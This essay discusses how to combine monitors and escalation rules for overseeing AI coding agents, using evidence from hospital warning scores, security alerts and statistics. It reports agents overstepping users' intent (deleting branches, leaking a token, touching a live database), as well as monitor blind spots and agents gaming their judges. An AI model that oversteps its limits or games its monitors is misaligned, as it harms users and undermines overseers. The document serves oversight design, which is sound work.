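# Written escalation rules and learned aggregators for monitoring AI agents

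## What an escalation decision is and how it can be made

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and operates other software. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, but a few are not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, comes to run some commands without asking. It gives examples from the company's incident log, in which agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run changes on a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than its user intended.

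One safeguard is to have a person approve every action beforehand, as Claude Code did by default for a long time, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. The company also hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and one request in each session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. They may have been less careful than real users because they were in a test environment and not working on their own code, but that less easily explains why refusals fell over the course of a session.

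Organisations that run agents also run monitors, which are programs or models that examine an action and return an alarm or a suspicion score. The simplest kind is a pattern matcher, which compares the action with a list of forbidden forms. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an agent writing outside its permitted directory, where asking a language model would only add noise. Other questions depend on context, such as whether a plan to change a database includes a credible way to reverse the change. A language model can judge these by applying written criteria to a record of what the agent did. A newer kind of monitor, usually called a probe, is a small classifier whose input is the activity inside the agent's own neural network. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an agent cheats on a task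 to get the reward.

A large developer may use all of these at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes first, then review by a model, investigation by an agent, further automated investigation, and finally a human response.

Several monitors may give different answers about an action, but the system must either let it pass, block it or escalate it. Escalation means sending an action or case to a person, or to a stricter check, before or after it takes effect. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) draw a useful distinction between the upstream systems that generate alerts and the separate downstream task of working out which alerts deserve an analyst's time. Improving the monitors is upstream work, while the escalation decision is downstream and has to use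 the monitors as they are, including their errors.

An escalation is only a notification unless somebody can act on it. Jarmak says each flag needs, among other things, a named person responsible for the decision, the evidence behind the flag, a statement of what stays paused, and the event that restarts it.

### Three designs

A written rule is a condition, set by people, that always gives the same decision for the same inputs. In Claude Code, for example, if the automatic check refuses the agent's actions three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. With several monitors, the rule usually depends on the combination of their outputs. Three monitors that each return only "alarm" or "no alarm" can produce eight combinations, and a written rule is in effect a list of the combinations that go to a person.

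A learned aggregator is a model trained on past cases to combine several monitor outputs into one score or decision. People supply the cases and label the real failures, and training determines how much each alarm, or each combination of alarms, should change the score (statisticians express this amount as a likelihood ratio). Roelofs et al. (2024) built one for security alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It identified all 592 known attacks in the data, with two false alarms.

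A system that scores cases needs a threshold, and it escalates any case that scores at or above it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) gives each action *a* a risk score *s(a)* between 0 and 100, and the system lets the action through only if *s(a)* is below the threshold θ. Lowering θ catches more failures but sends more harmless actions to people. The choice of θ depends on how bad each kind of error is, so facts about the monitors cannot settle it. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless escalation, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should never run. With those weights, on 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty for Turan's automated check was to escalate almost everything. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio between the penalties would have given a different answer.

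A layered design uses a learned score but limits its effect with written rules that can force or forbid escalation. These are called override rules because they decide a case regardless of the combined score. Claude Code is close to this design, though it uses a single model to judge each action instead of combining several monitors. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder and tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. Most other actions go to the model. Other rules, which Anthropic calls hard denies, cover actions that the automatic check is meant never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. Banks also place rules over trained scores. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an experimental version in which a case went to a person if an investigating agent contradicted a classifier whose score was far from the middle of its range.

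The two designs differ in how they set the method for combining the monitors' outputs. People write it in a rule-based system, while a learned aggregator gets it from training. Even so, the monitors in a rule-based system are often trained models, and a learned aggregator still has a threshold that somebody wrote down.

### A day of 100,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real failures, is 0.01%. The company's review capacity, the number of cases people can examine in a given time, is 300 a day. Three people working eight hours each would have just under five minutes per case.

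Treating 300 as a fixed limit is a simplification. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures load per reviewer, per level of risk and per period, because an hour of difficult cases is a different load from an hour of easy ones. Turan models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional case, down to a floor of 20%. Turan assumed this curve because it was plausible and did not fit it to data on real people. Unlike a fixed limit, the curve accounts for extra cases making the review of other cases worse past a certain point.

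Two numbers describe each monitor. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. (For a whole escalation design the definitions are the same, with "escalates" in place of "flags".)

- Monitor A has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.
- Monitor B has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.2%.
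- Monitor C has a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 0.01%.

Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a miss by A says nothing about whether B will miss too.

The first rule is "escalate on any alarm". A harmful action escapes it only if all three monitors miss the action, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, so the rule catches 94.4% of failures, or 9.4 of the 10. A harmless action triggers no alarm with probability 0.99 × 0.998 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.9879. The other 1.21% of the 99,990 harmless actions cause about 1,208 false alarms.

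That makes 1,217 cases for 300 reviews. If the reviewers pick cases at random, they get through about a quarter of them and find 2.3 of the harmful actions on average. The rest are among the three-quarters that nobody opens, a fraction Ndichu and colleagues call the uninvestigated rate. They treat a high rate as one sign of alert fatigue.

The rule "escalate if B or C raises an alarm" leaves out the noisiest monitor. B and C both miss a harmful action with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the rule catches 7.2 of 10 harmful actions on average. It also produces about 210 false alarms, for a total of about 217 escalations, which leaves about 80 of the day's reviews unused.

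The rule "escalate if any two agree" is much stricter. At least two monitors flag a harmful action 61.2% of the time, which gives 6.1 catches. The rule escalates a harmless action only if at least two monitors flag it by mistake, which is very rare if their errors are independent. A and B both do so with probability 0.01 × 0.002, or one in 50,000, and the other pairs hardly ever do. This gives about 2 false alarms a day.

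The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of escalated cases that are real failures.

| What triggers escalation | Harmful actions caught (of 10) | False alarms a day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8.0 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| B alone | 6.0 | 200 | 2.9% |
| C alone | 3.0 | 10 | 23% |
| Any alarm | 9.4 | 1,208 | 0.8% |
| B or C | 7.2 | 210 | 3.3% |
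| Any two | 6.1 | 2 | 74% |

Switching from "any two" to "B or C" catches about one more failure a day but requires roughly 210 more reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure does and what else the reviewers could do with the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the monitors are independent. Suppose instead that they overlap completely, so that B flags only things that A also flags, and C flags only things that B also flags. Then "any alarm" gives the same results as A alone, with 8 catches and 1,000 false alarms, and "any two" gives the same results as B alone, with 6 catches and 200 false alarms instead of 2. Real monitors presumably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Two judges that run on the same language model are likely to share some blind spots, and an odd-looking but harmless command may well set off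 every monitor at once.

### Why harmless actions supply most of the alarms

A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% sounds accurate. Jarmak turns the percentage into a count: 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. What matters to the reviewer is how that count compares with the number of real failures, and the comparison depends on the base rate. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

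positive predictive value = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

For monitor A this is 8 real failures among about 1,008 alarms, or 0.8%. Making A perfectly sensitive would hardly help, since 10 real failures among 1,010 alarms is still about 1%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half of A's alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.008%, a factor of 125.

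In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) showed that, under reasonable assumptions about how rare attacks are, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. The rate such software needs may be unattainably low. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the event is.

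The same arithmetic is a reason for caution with test results. On a test set in which one action in ten is harmful, 90% of monitor A's alarms will be correct, with no change to the monitor itself.

The AUROC, a popular summary measure, does not depend on the base rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, monitor A has an AUROC of about 0.90 and monitor C about 0.65. By this measure, C is the weakest of the three monitors by a wide margin, yet nearly one in four of its alarms is real, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of A's. AUROC is a fair way to compare how well two scores rank cases overall, but for a team that can examine 300 cases out of 100,000, only the very top of the ranking matters.

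Public figures suggest that a base rate of one in 10,000 may be too high. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest level. That is fewer than one session in 10,000, and the rate per action is probably lower because a session contains many actions. The count excludes any failures the monitor missed, which would raise the true rate. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement, apparently from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, that about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large security operation were linked to true attacks. The share of attacks among all network events must be smaller still, because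 a detector had already flagged the events behind those alerts as suspicious.

### Evidence from hospitals, banks and security teams

Much of the evidence on how to combine warnings comes from fields that faced the problem long before AI agents existed. Hospital wards add up scores for vital signs to decide when to call a doctor. Banks decide which payments to hold, and security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, decide which alerts to investigate. All of them have weak signals, rare failures and too few people. They also get information about outcomes, since a ward finds out whether the patient got worse and a fraudulent payment tends to come to light when the cardholder complains.

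Security teams collect labels as a by-product of their work. At the centre that *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied, an alert counts as true if investigating it led to an incident report, meaning at least one step of an attack succeeded. These labels are flawed because failed attacks mostly count as false alarms and uninvestigated alerts cannot count as true. But they are plentiful, with one client, a large educational institution, accounting for more than 28 million alerts.

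For agents, labelled failures are much scarcer. When Anthropic tested its automatic check, it had 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions but only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. The check missed about nine of the 52, or 17%. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A learned aggregator needs more examples than that to train on, and anyone writing a rule also needs examples to test whether it works.

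People may not agree on the labels either. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments, who sorted the same 125 actions by risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Simulated reviewers are weak evidence about real ones, but Turan seems right to contrast these labels with those in bank fraud, where a disputed payment can eventually be verified. Whether an agent should have deployed code without asking may stay a matter of opinion.

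Labels also become outdated because of drift, which is a change in the cases or in behaviour that makes an old rule or model less accurate. Jarmak describes how drift affects every kind of monitor, with rules drifting when policies or data formats change and judges drifting when the underlying model or the mix of cases changes. Drift happens in every field, but a company that replaces the model inside its agent changes the behaviour of all its agents on the same day, so past failures may be a poor guide to future ones.

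Another difference is that an agent may understand its monitors. A patient does not try to keep a warning score low, while a fraudster tries to stay below the bank's threshold but has to work from outside, mostly by trial and error. An agent's model may have learned about monitoring from published descriptions in its training data, and the agent also writes much of the text that a judge would read. Anthropic removed the agent's own messages from the input to its automatic check so that the agent cannot make a dangerous action look approved by arguing for it. Fraud and network security are therefore better guides to gaming than hospitals are, though the problem is probably worse with agents than in either field.

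Agents also act fast. The 100,000 actions in the example come to more than one a second around the clock, while a nurse may take a patient's readings every few hours. An agent that waits for a reviewer sits idle. If it carries on, Jarmak points out, the rejection may arrive after later actions have built on the bad one. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor checked sessions after the fact and that OpenAI hoped eventually to check actions before they ran. Claude Code already checks actions before they run, mostly without a human reviewer. A blocked agent gets the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and takes no human time. Hospital wards have no equivalent, and other fields' figures for tolerable numbers of false alarms apply only to the cases that reach a person.

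## The case for written rules

Supporters of written rules point first to the shortage of labelled failures. A company can adopt the rule "escalate if monitor B or C raises an alarm" on the day it switches its monitors on, before anyone has confirmed a real failure. A learned aggregator first needs past cases that people have labelled.

A short rule is also easy to check. With three monitors, an engineer can read the decision for all eight combinations of alarms before the rule goes live. The engineer can also run last month's actions through the rule and count how many would have gone to a person. That count needs no labels, because it depends on how often the monitors raise alarms, not on whether the alarms were right. If an auditor later asks why a harmful action got through, the engineer can explain that only monitor A raised an alarm and the rule ignores A on its own. If monitor B starts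 flagging every use of a new tool, someone can write an exception that afternoon and know exactly which cases it will affect. Retraining a learned aggregator to fix the same problem may also change the scores of unrelated cases.

These advantages shrink as a rule grows. Ten monitors produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody is likely to read them all carefully. A points system keeps the rule short, because people choose only the points for each warning sign and a threshold for the total. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service have used one widely since 2012.

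### How the National Early Warning Score works

Nurses routinely record a patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and a few other signs. Before 2012, hospitals turned these readings into warnings with many different scores, so staff who changed hospitals had to learn a new one. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the current version of the common score that replaced them. It applies to patients aged 16 or over who are not pregnant. Each reading earns between 0 and 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. These are the Royal College of Physicians bands:

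| Reading | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or fewer; 131 or more |
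| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The nurse adds up the points, which can total from 0 to 20. At 1 to 4, a nurse decides whether to check the patient more often or call for help. At 5 or 6, the patient gets an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or a specialist nurse. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment.

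Two rules can override the total score. A score of 3 for any single sign calls for an urgent ward-based response, even if every other sign is normal. Staff who are worried about a patient can also escalate regardless of the total. Both rules only add escalations to those the total already requires.

Suppose a man arrives with a chest infection. He takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points), his oxygen saturation is 94% without extra oxygen (1), his systolic blood pressure is 108 (1), his pulse is 104 (1), he is alert (0) and his temperature is 38.4°C (1). No single reading is extreme, but the total is 6, so he needs an urgent review. The nurse then gives him oxygen and his saturation rises to 96%. He loses the point for low saturation but gains 2 for the oxygen, so his total rises to 7 and he needs the emergency team. Oxygen scores points because the improved saturation could otherwise hide the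 problem that made the treatment necessary.

Suppose another patient has normal readings but has become confused since the morning. Her total is only 3, so a nurse would normally decide what to do. The single-sign trigger brings a doctor instead, but it also leads to extra calls across a whole hospital.

Anyone with the chart can reproduce these results by hand. There are 4,096 possible combinations of points, so a computer can list every one along with the response it triggers. The score is also easy to teach, and by 2017 more than 122,000 NHS staff had completed the online training. But standardising a rule makes it harder to change quickly. The Royal College of Physicians insists that hospitals with electronic records leave the scoring and thresholds unaltered, and it first revised the score five years after the original. A company with one rule for its own agents doesn't have this constraint.

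### Which parts came from data

NEWS grew out of an earlier score called ViEWS. Prytherch, Smith and colleagues (2010, *ViEWS*) based that score on the medical literature, existing knowledge of how vital signs relate to outcomes, and 198,755 sets of readings from 35,585 admissions to one hospital. As Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2013) explain in *The ability of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to discriminate patients at risk*, the team adjusted the boundaries between the bands by trial and error to improve the score's prediction of death within 24 hours.

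A College working group then made small changes based on clinical opinion. The database contained few extreme readings, so the group assigned 3 points to an extreme value of any vital sign. A pulse of 40 or below had scored only 2 in ViEWS, according to Medical Algorithms' *ViEWS VitalPAC Early Warning Score of Prytherch et al*. The group also cut the points for extra oxygen from 3 to 2. The responses to each total are also recommendations, because vital signs alone cannot determine who should come to the bedside or how quickly.

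NEWS therefore only partly supports the claim that rules need no labelled failures. A hospital can use NEWS without labelled failures of its own, but its designers had 1,999 sets of readings taken within a day before a death. Anthropic had 52 agent failures.

An attempt to do without human judgement helps show what it added. In *Decision-tree early warning score (DTEWS) validates the design of the National Early Warning Score*, Badriyah, Briggs and colleagues used the same records to train a decision tree, a model that repeatedly splits cases into groups with different risks. Groups with a below-average risk of death got 0 points, and those with more than three times the average risk got 3. The resulting score was almost the same as NEWS and ranked patients about equally well. But none of the patients with a temperature below 32.1°C had died within 24 hours, so the method gave severe hypothermia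 0 points. The researchers overruled it and assigned 3. There were presumably very few such patients, and the data could not show that their survival was luck, but a doctor reading the chart would spot the mistake at once.

### Why equal weights do so well

Dawes (1979) argued in the well-known paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that statistically fitted weights often do no better than weights that people choose. The ordinary method, regression, finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes compared it with putting every predictor on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights.

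One comparison used a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the previous college to predict how teachers would later rate 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon. Regression weights fitted to half the students gave predictions for the other half that correlated 0.38 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Equal weights reached 0.48. With 90 students at the University of Illinois and ten predictors of their grades, equal weights reached 0.60 and regression 0.57. Regression did clearly better, at 0.46 to 0.34, in a study that used 11 personality scores to predict the diagnoses of 861 psychiatric patients.

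The number of cases seems to explain much of this pattern. When the sample is small, regression can fit its weights to chance differences between predictors, a problem that equal weights avoid. Dawes estimated that regression matches equal weights at around 15 or 20 cases per predictor, though this also depends on how the predictors relate to each other and to the outcome.

Equal weights also lose less than one might expect, because many different weightings produce similar rankings. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated and vary equally, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different predictor. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" to describe how little difference it makes to change the weights when they are near the best ones. The direction of each predictor does matter, and someone has to know it in advance.

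This supports simple rules more than expert weights. Dawes also tested weights taken from models of how human judges had weighed the evidence, and equal weights beat them in every study. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. A company following this advice would have its engineers choose the monitors and then count every alarm equally, without a long debate about whether one monitor deserves 2 points or 3.

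Dawes was not studying rare failures, and a correlation, like AUROC, measures the whole ranking rather than only the top, so his result may not carry over to monitoring. The earlier example with three independent monitors provides a test. If reviewers start with the actions that set off the most monitors and choose at random among ties, they catch an average of 6.9 of the day's 10 harmful actions, compared with 2.3 if they choose at random among all flagged actions. The best possible weights would also break the ties, putting C's alarms ahead of B's and B's ahead of A's, and would catch 7.4. Counting alarms therefore achieves about nine-tenths of the improvement over random choice that the best weights would. If the monitors overlap completely, counting gives the best order, and both methods catch 6.2.

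A learned aggregator would also have to estimate those best weights. Suppose it trained on a set the size of Anthropic's, with 52 failures and 10,000 harmless actions. Monitor C should have the largest weight because it raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 harmless actions. In this training set it would raise one false alarm on average, with a 37% chance of raising none, so the data could hardly distinguish a very low false-alarm rate from an even lower one.

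Rare combinations are harder still. Only 2.4% of failures set off only C, so there is a 28% chance that none of the 52 would do so. A model that learned each combination separately could then conclude that an action that sets off only C is harmless, when it is more than 200 times as likely to be harmful as an average action. This is the same mistake as giving hypothermia 0 points. A model with one weight per monitor would avoid it. Harmless cases are plentiful, so we can apply Dawes's ratio to the failures alone. By that ratio, 52 failures would be roughly enough to fit the weights for three monitors but not for ten.

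### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have found something similar when they combine forecasts. Suppose two forecasts are right on average, their errors have variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂², and *σ*₁₂ is the covariance, which measures how far they err together. The weight on the first forecast that minimises the expected squared error, with the rest going to the second, is

*w* = (*σ*₂² − *σ*₁₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*σ*₁₂).

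Bates and Granger proposed this approach in 1969. But in practice a plain average often does better than weights estimated from past errors, a result Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that this result recurs in simulations and real data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle.

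Most explanations concern estimation error. The formula gives the best weight only if the true variances and covariance are known, and a forecaster has to estimate them. Suppose one forecast has an error variance of 1, the other has 1.2, and their errors are independent. The best weight on the better forecast is 0.545, which gives the combination an error variance of 0.5455. Equal weights give 0.55, which is less than 1% worse. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a forecaster needs about 120 past observations before the estimated weight does better on average than one half. With fewer observations, the estimated weight tends to be further from the best weight than one half is. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) demonstrates this possibility more generally.

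Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue instead that the usual statistical tests are too weak to detect when estimated weights are better. In one of their simulations the best weight was 0.25, far from equal, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations the test detected the advantage less than half the time. They also blame the usual practice of fitting each forecasting model first and the weights afterwards. They show that fitting everything together beats equal weights except in trivial cases. The equivalent for AI agents would be to train all the monitors and their combination together, which is hard when some monitors are pattern matchers or language models from another company.

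Learned weights can beat simple averages when there is plenty of data. The second-best method in the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 series, learned to weight nine standard models from the features of each series. The forecast combination puzzle therefore supports simple combinations mainly when past cases are few or conditions are changing, the two situations where *Forecast combinations* recommends a plain average. Both currently apply to agent failures, though economists usually try to reduce the average error of a numerical forecast rather than find rare events.

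### Five hypotheses about security alerts

A closer parallel is risk-based alerting in network security. Analysts write down general beliefs about what makes an alert suspicious, and the system uses them to score alerts from many detectors. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) say the approach is fully explainable and needs no training data. Companies that adopted it had reported large reductions in alerts, but nobody had tested it systematically.

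The researchers collected rules from practitioners' guides and talks, and reduced most of them to three hypotheses. An alert is more suspicious if many alerts affect the same machine within a short time, if those alerts are of many different types, or if its type is rare. The researchers also hypothesized that an alert is more suspicious if the detector's author marked it as severe, or if alerts of its type do not recur at regular intervals. A small program for each of the five hypotheses gives every alert a score between 0 and 1, and a weighted average of these scores determines the order in which analysts see the alerts.

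On eight collections of alerts, the combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The best single hypothesis, variety of alert types, reached 0.87. In one collection, 51 of 1,819 alerts came from an attack. Analysts who reviewed the top tenth of alerts would have found 50 of those 51 with the combined score and about 8 with the severity ranking.

People wrote the hypotheses, but labelled alerts determined the weights, so the claim about training data needs a qualification. For each collection, the researchers tried 1,001 sets of weights and kept the one with the highest AUROC. They then tested each collection with the average of the best weights from the other seven, so no collection's own labels set the weights used to test it. An organisation could therefore use the method without labelling its own alerts, but it would need weights derived from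 alerts that others had labelled. The test is also easier than it looks because the eight collections come from only five environments. Three of these supplied two collections each, so the weights for one collection could draw on alerts from the same simulated attack.

Even so, the exact weights do not seem to matter much. The best weights differed widely between collections, but the borrowed average weights still scored 0.92, against 0.97 for weights tuned to each collection's own answers. This looks like Dawes's flat maximum. Uetz and colleagues do not report how five equal weights performed, which would have been useful to know.

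The 0.92 figure depends on alerts both before and after the one being scored, which means a delay of about 30 minutes. A system that must decide before an agent's command runs can use only earlier alerts, and the mean then falls to 0.75, barely better than severity. An agent monitor that flagged the top tenth of 100,000 actions would also produce 10,000 cases, far more than 300 reviews can cover.

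### When experts get the weights wrong

The main objection to written rules is that experts can be badly wrong, and nothing in a rule corrects the error. Two of the five security hypotheses, rarity and irregular timing, did not rank alerts significantly better than chance on average, though both sound like reasonable signs of an attack. On two of the collections they came close to ranking the alerts backwards, with an AUROC below 0.1. In one of these, attacks were rare, but the attack produced thousands of identical alerts within two minutes, while most of the harmless alerts were routine logins spread across the day. This kind of error is worse than a poorly chosen weight because it gets the direction wrong, and Dawes's argument assumes that people know the direction.

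Smith and colleagues compared NEWS with 33 other hospital early warning scores. For predicting death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care admission within a day, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.873, and the others ranged from 0.736 to 0.834. For predicting unplanned intensive care admission alone, the lowest AUROC was 0.570, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The comparison favours NEWS because it used the same records on which the team had tuned ViEWS. However, the College cites later studies in other settings that also found NEWS worked well. The 33 other scores varied considerably in quality, and a hospital using a poor one could not have found that out by reading it.

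NEWS also had a flaw in how it scored oxygen saturation. Some patients with chronic lung disease should have a saturation of 88–92%, because too much oxygen can harm them. The original chart gave them 2 or 3 points for a saturation in that range, which might have encouraged staff to give them more oxygen.

Supporters of rules reply that a visible mistake is easier to repair. Clinicians could see which line of the chart caused the oxygen problem, and the 2017 version added a separate scale for these patients without changing the points for anyone else. Combining several signs also limits the effect of a poorly chosen one. The two weak security hypotheses together had only a fifth of the total weight on average, and removing both raised the mean AUROC from 0.92 to 0.93.

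They can also point out that checking a rule takes fewer labelled failures than training a model. With 52 failures, the measured AUROC of a score close to guessing would be uncertain by about ±0.08. That is too imprecise to choose between two good scores, but precise enough to tell a score like NEWS from one with an AUROC of 0.570.

This reply is convincing for errors that somebody notices. It is less convincing for failures that the rule misses, because reviewers mostly see the cases it escalates. A company can run a written rule without labelled failures, but it still has to find some to learn whether the rule works, for example by having people examine a random sample of the actions the rule let through.

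## The case for a learned aggregator

A company that collects labelled failures to check its rule can also use them to set the weights. The argument for doing so is that people are bad at combining signals, as Dawes pointed out, and a model fitted to past cases can combine them better, particularly when the signals overlap.

Evidence for the first half of that argument goes back almost a century. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes a study of a thousand men who came before the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors and added up the scores. The totals predicted who would break parole at least as well as either of two prison psychiatrists did. In a 2000 review of 136 such comparisons, formulas were clearly more accurate in 46% and experts in fewer than 6%, with little difference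 in the rest.

These studies compare a fixed formula with a person judging case by case, so they count against letting engineers judge each alarm as it comes. They don't show that a formula fitted to data beats one that people write. Burgess's formula gave every factor the same weight, as Dawes later recommended.

Recht's explanation of the results is that, when success is measured as an average over many cases, the best prediction for a group of cases with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. Three yes-or-no monitors sort actions into eight groups. Someone who knew the share of harmful actions in each group could do no better than to review the groups from the highest share to the lowest, provided that future actions resemble past ones. A learned aggregator estimates those shares.

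### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which order is best. Let *x* stand for everything the monitors report about an action. The likelihood ratio compares how often harmful and harmless actions produce that report:

*L*(*x*) = P(*x* | harmful) / P(*x* | harmless).

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a design that escalates whenever *L*(*x*) is above some threshold *t* has at least as high a sensitivity as any other design with the same false positive rate.

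*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains the result as a trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. Adding a report *x* to the escalation list raises sensitivity by P(*x* | harmful) and the false positive rate by P(*x* | harmless). The list should therefore start with the reports that have the highest ratio of the first increase to the second, and *t* is the ratio at which it stops. In the example with monitors A, B and C, accepting 100 false alarms from actions that set off only A finds 0.22 failures on average, while accepting 100 from actions that set off only B finds 0.42. A team that reviews the first group but ignores the second can therefore find more failures on average, with the same number of false alarms, by replacing actions from the first group with actions from the second.

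The lemma assumes a fixed number of false alarms, but the same ranking is also best for a fixed number of reviews. The odds that an action is harmful equal the base-rate odds multiplied by *L*(*x*), so ranking actions by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that they are harmful.

### The Chair-Varshney rule

To use the lemma, someone has to know how often every combination of alarms occurs. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, found a shortcut for surveillance sensors that each send a yes or no to a central point. If the sensors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. With *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, the score of an action is

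the sum of log(*s* / *f*) over the monitors that fire, plus the sum of log((1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)) over those that stay silent.

An alarm raises the score and silence lowers it. An alarm from A multiplies the odds of harm by 80, one from B by 300 and one from C by 3,000. Silence from A multiplies the odds by 0.20, from B by 0.40 and from C by 0.70. C's silence lowers the odds the least because C misses most failures.

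The original rule also requires knowing the base rate and how serious each kind of error is (*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, 2025), but these affect only the threshold. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) replaces them with a fixed false positive rate, and a team that does a fixed number of reviews doesn't need them either. Medical researchers have also used the rule to combine detectors of sepsis in newborn babies (*Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools*, 2016).

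Applied to the day of 100,000 actions, with independent monitors, the rule gives this order:

| Monitors that fire | Likelihood ratio | Harmful actions a day | Harmless actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 72,000,000 | 1.44 | almost none |
| B and C | 182,000 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| A and C | 96,000 | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 16,800 | 3.36 | 2 |
| C only | 243 | 0.24 | 10 |
| B only | 42 | 0.84 | 198 |
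| A only | 22 | 2.24 | 998 |
| None | 0.06 | 0.56 | 98,782 |

The first six rows are exactly the cases where B or C fires, and they take 217 reviews. The other 83 reviews go to actions that set off only A. They find about 0.2 more failures, bringing the total to 7.4 out of 10.

So with a few yes-or-no monitors and known error rates, the best aggregator is a short rule. Thomopoulos and colleagues show that if the monitors all have the same error rates, the rule is even simpler and only counts alarms. This is a point in favor of written rules. The calculation adds a reason for choosing one rule over another and a way to change the rule when review capacity changes. With 20 reviews a day, the same table gives "escalate if C fires or any two agree".

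### What a short rule leaves out

Many monitors produce a graded score, and reducing it to a yes or no discards information. Thomopoulos and colleagues give an example with four identical detectors, each with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Escalating when at least two of them fire catches 99.95% of real events with a false positive rate of 1.4%. If the detectors send their raw measurements instead, the best combination catches 99.98% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one-fourteenth as many false alarms. This saves reviewers a lot of time when they spend most of it on false alarms.

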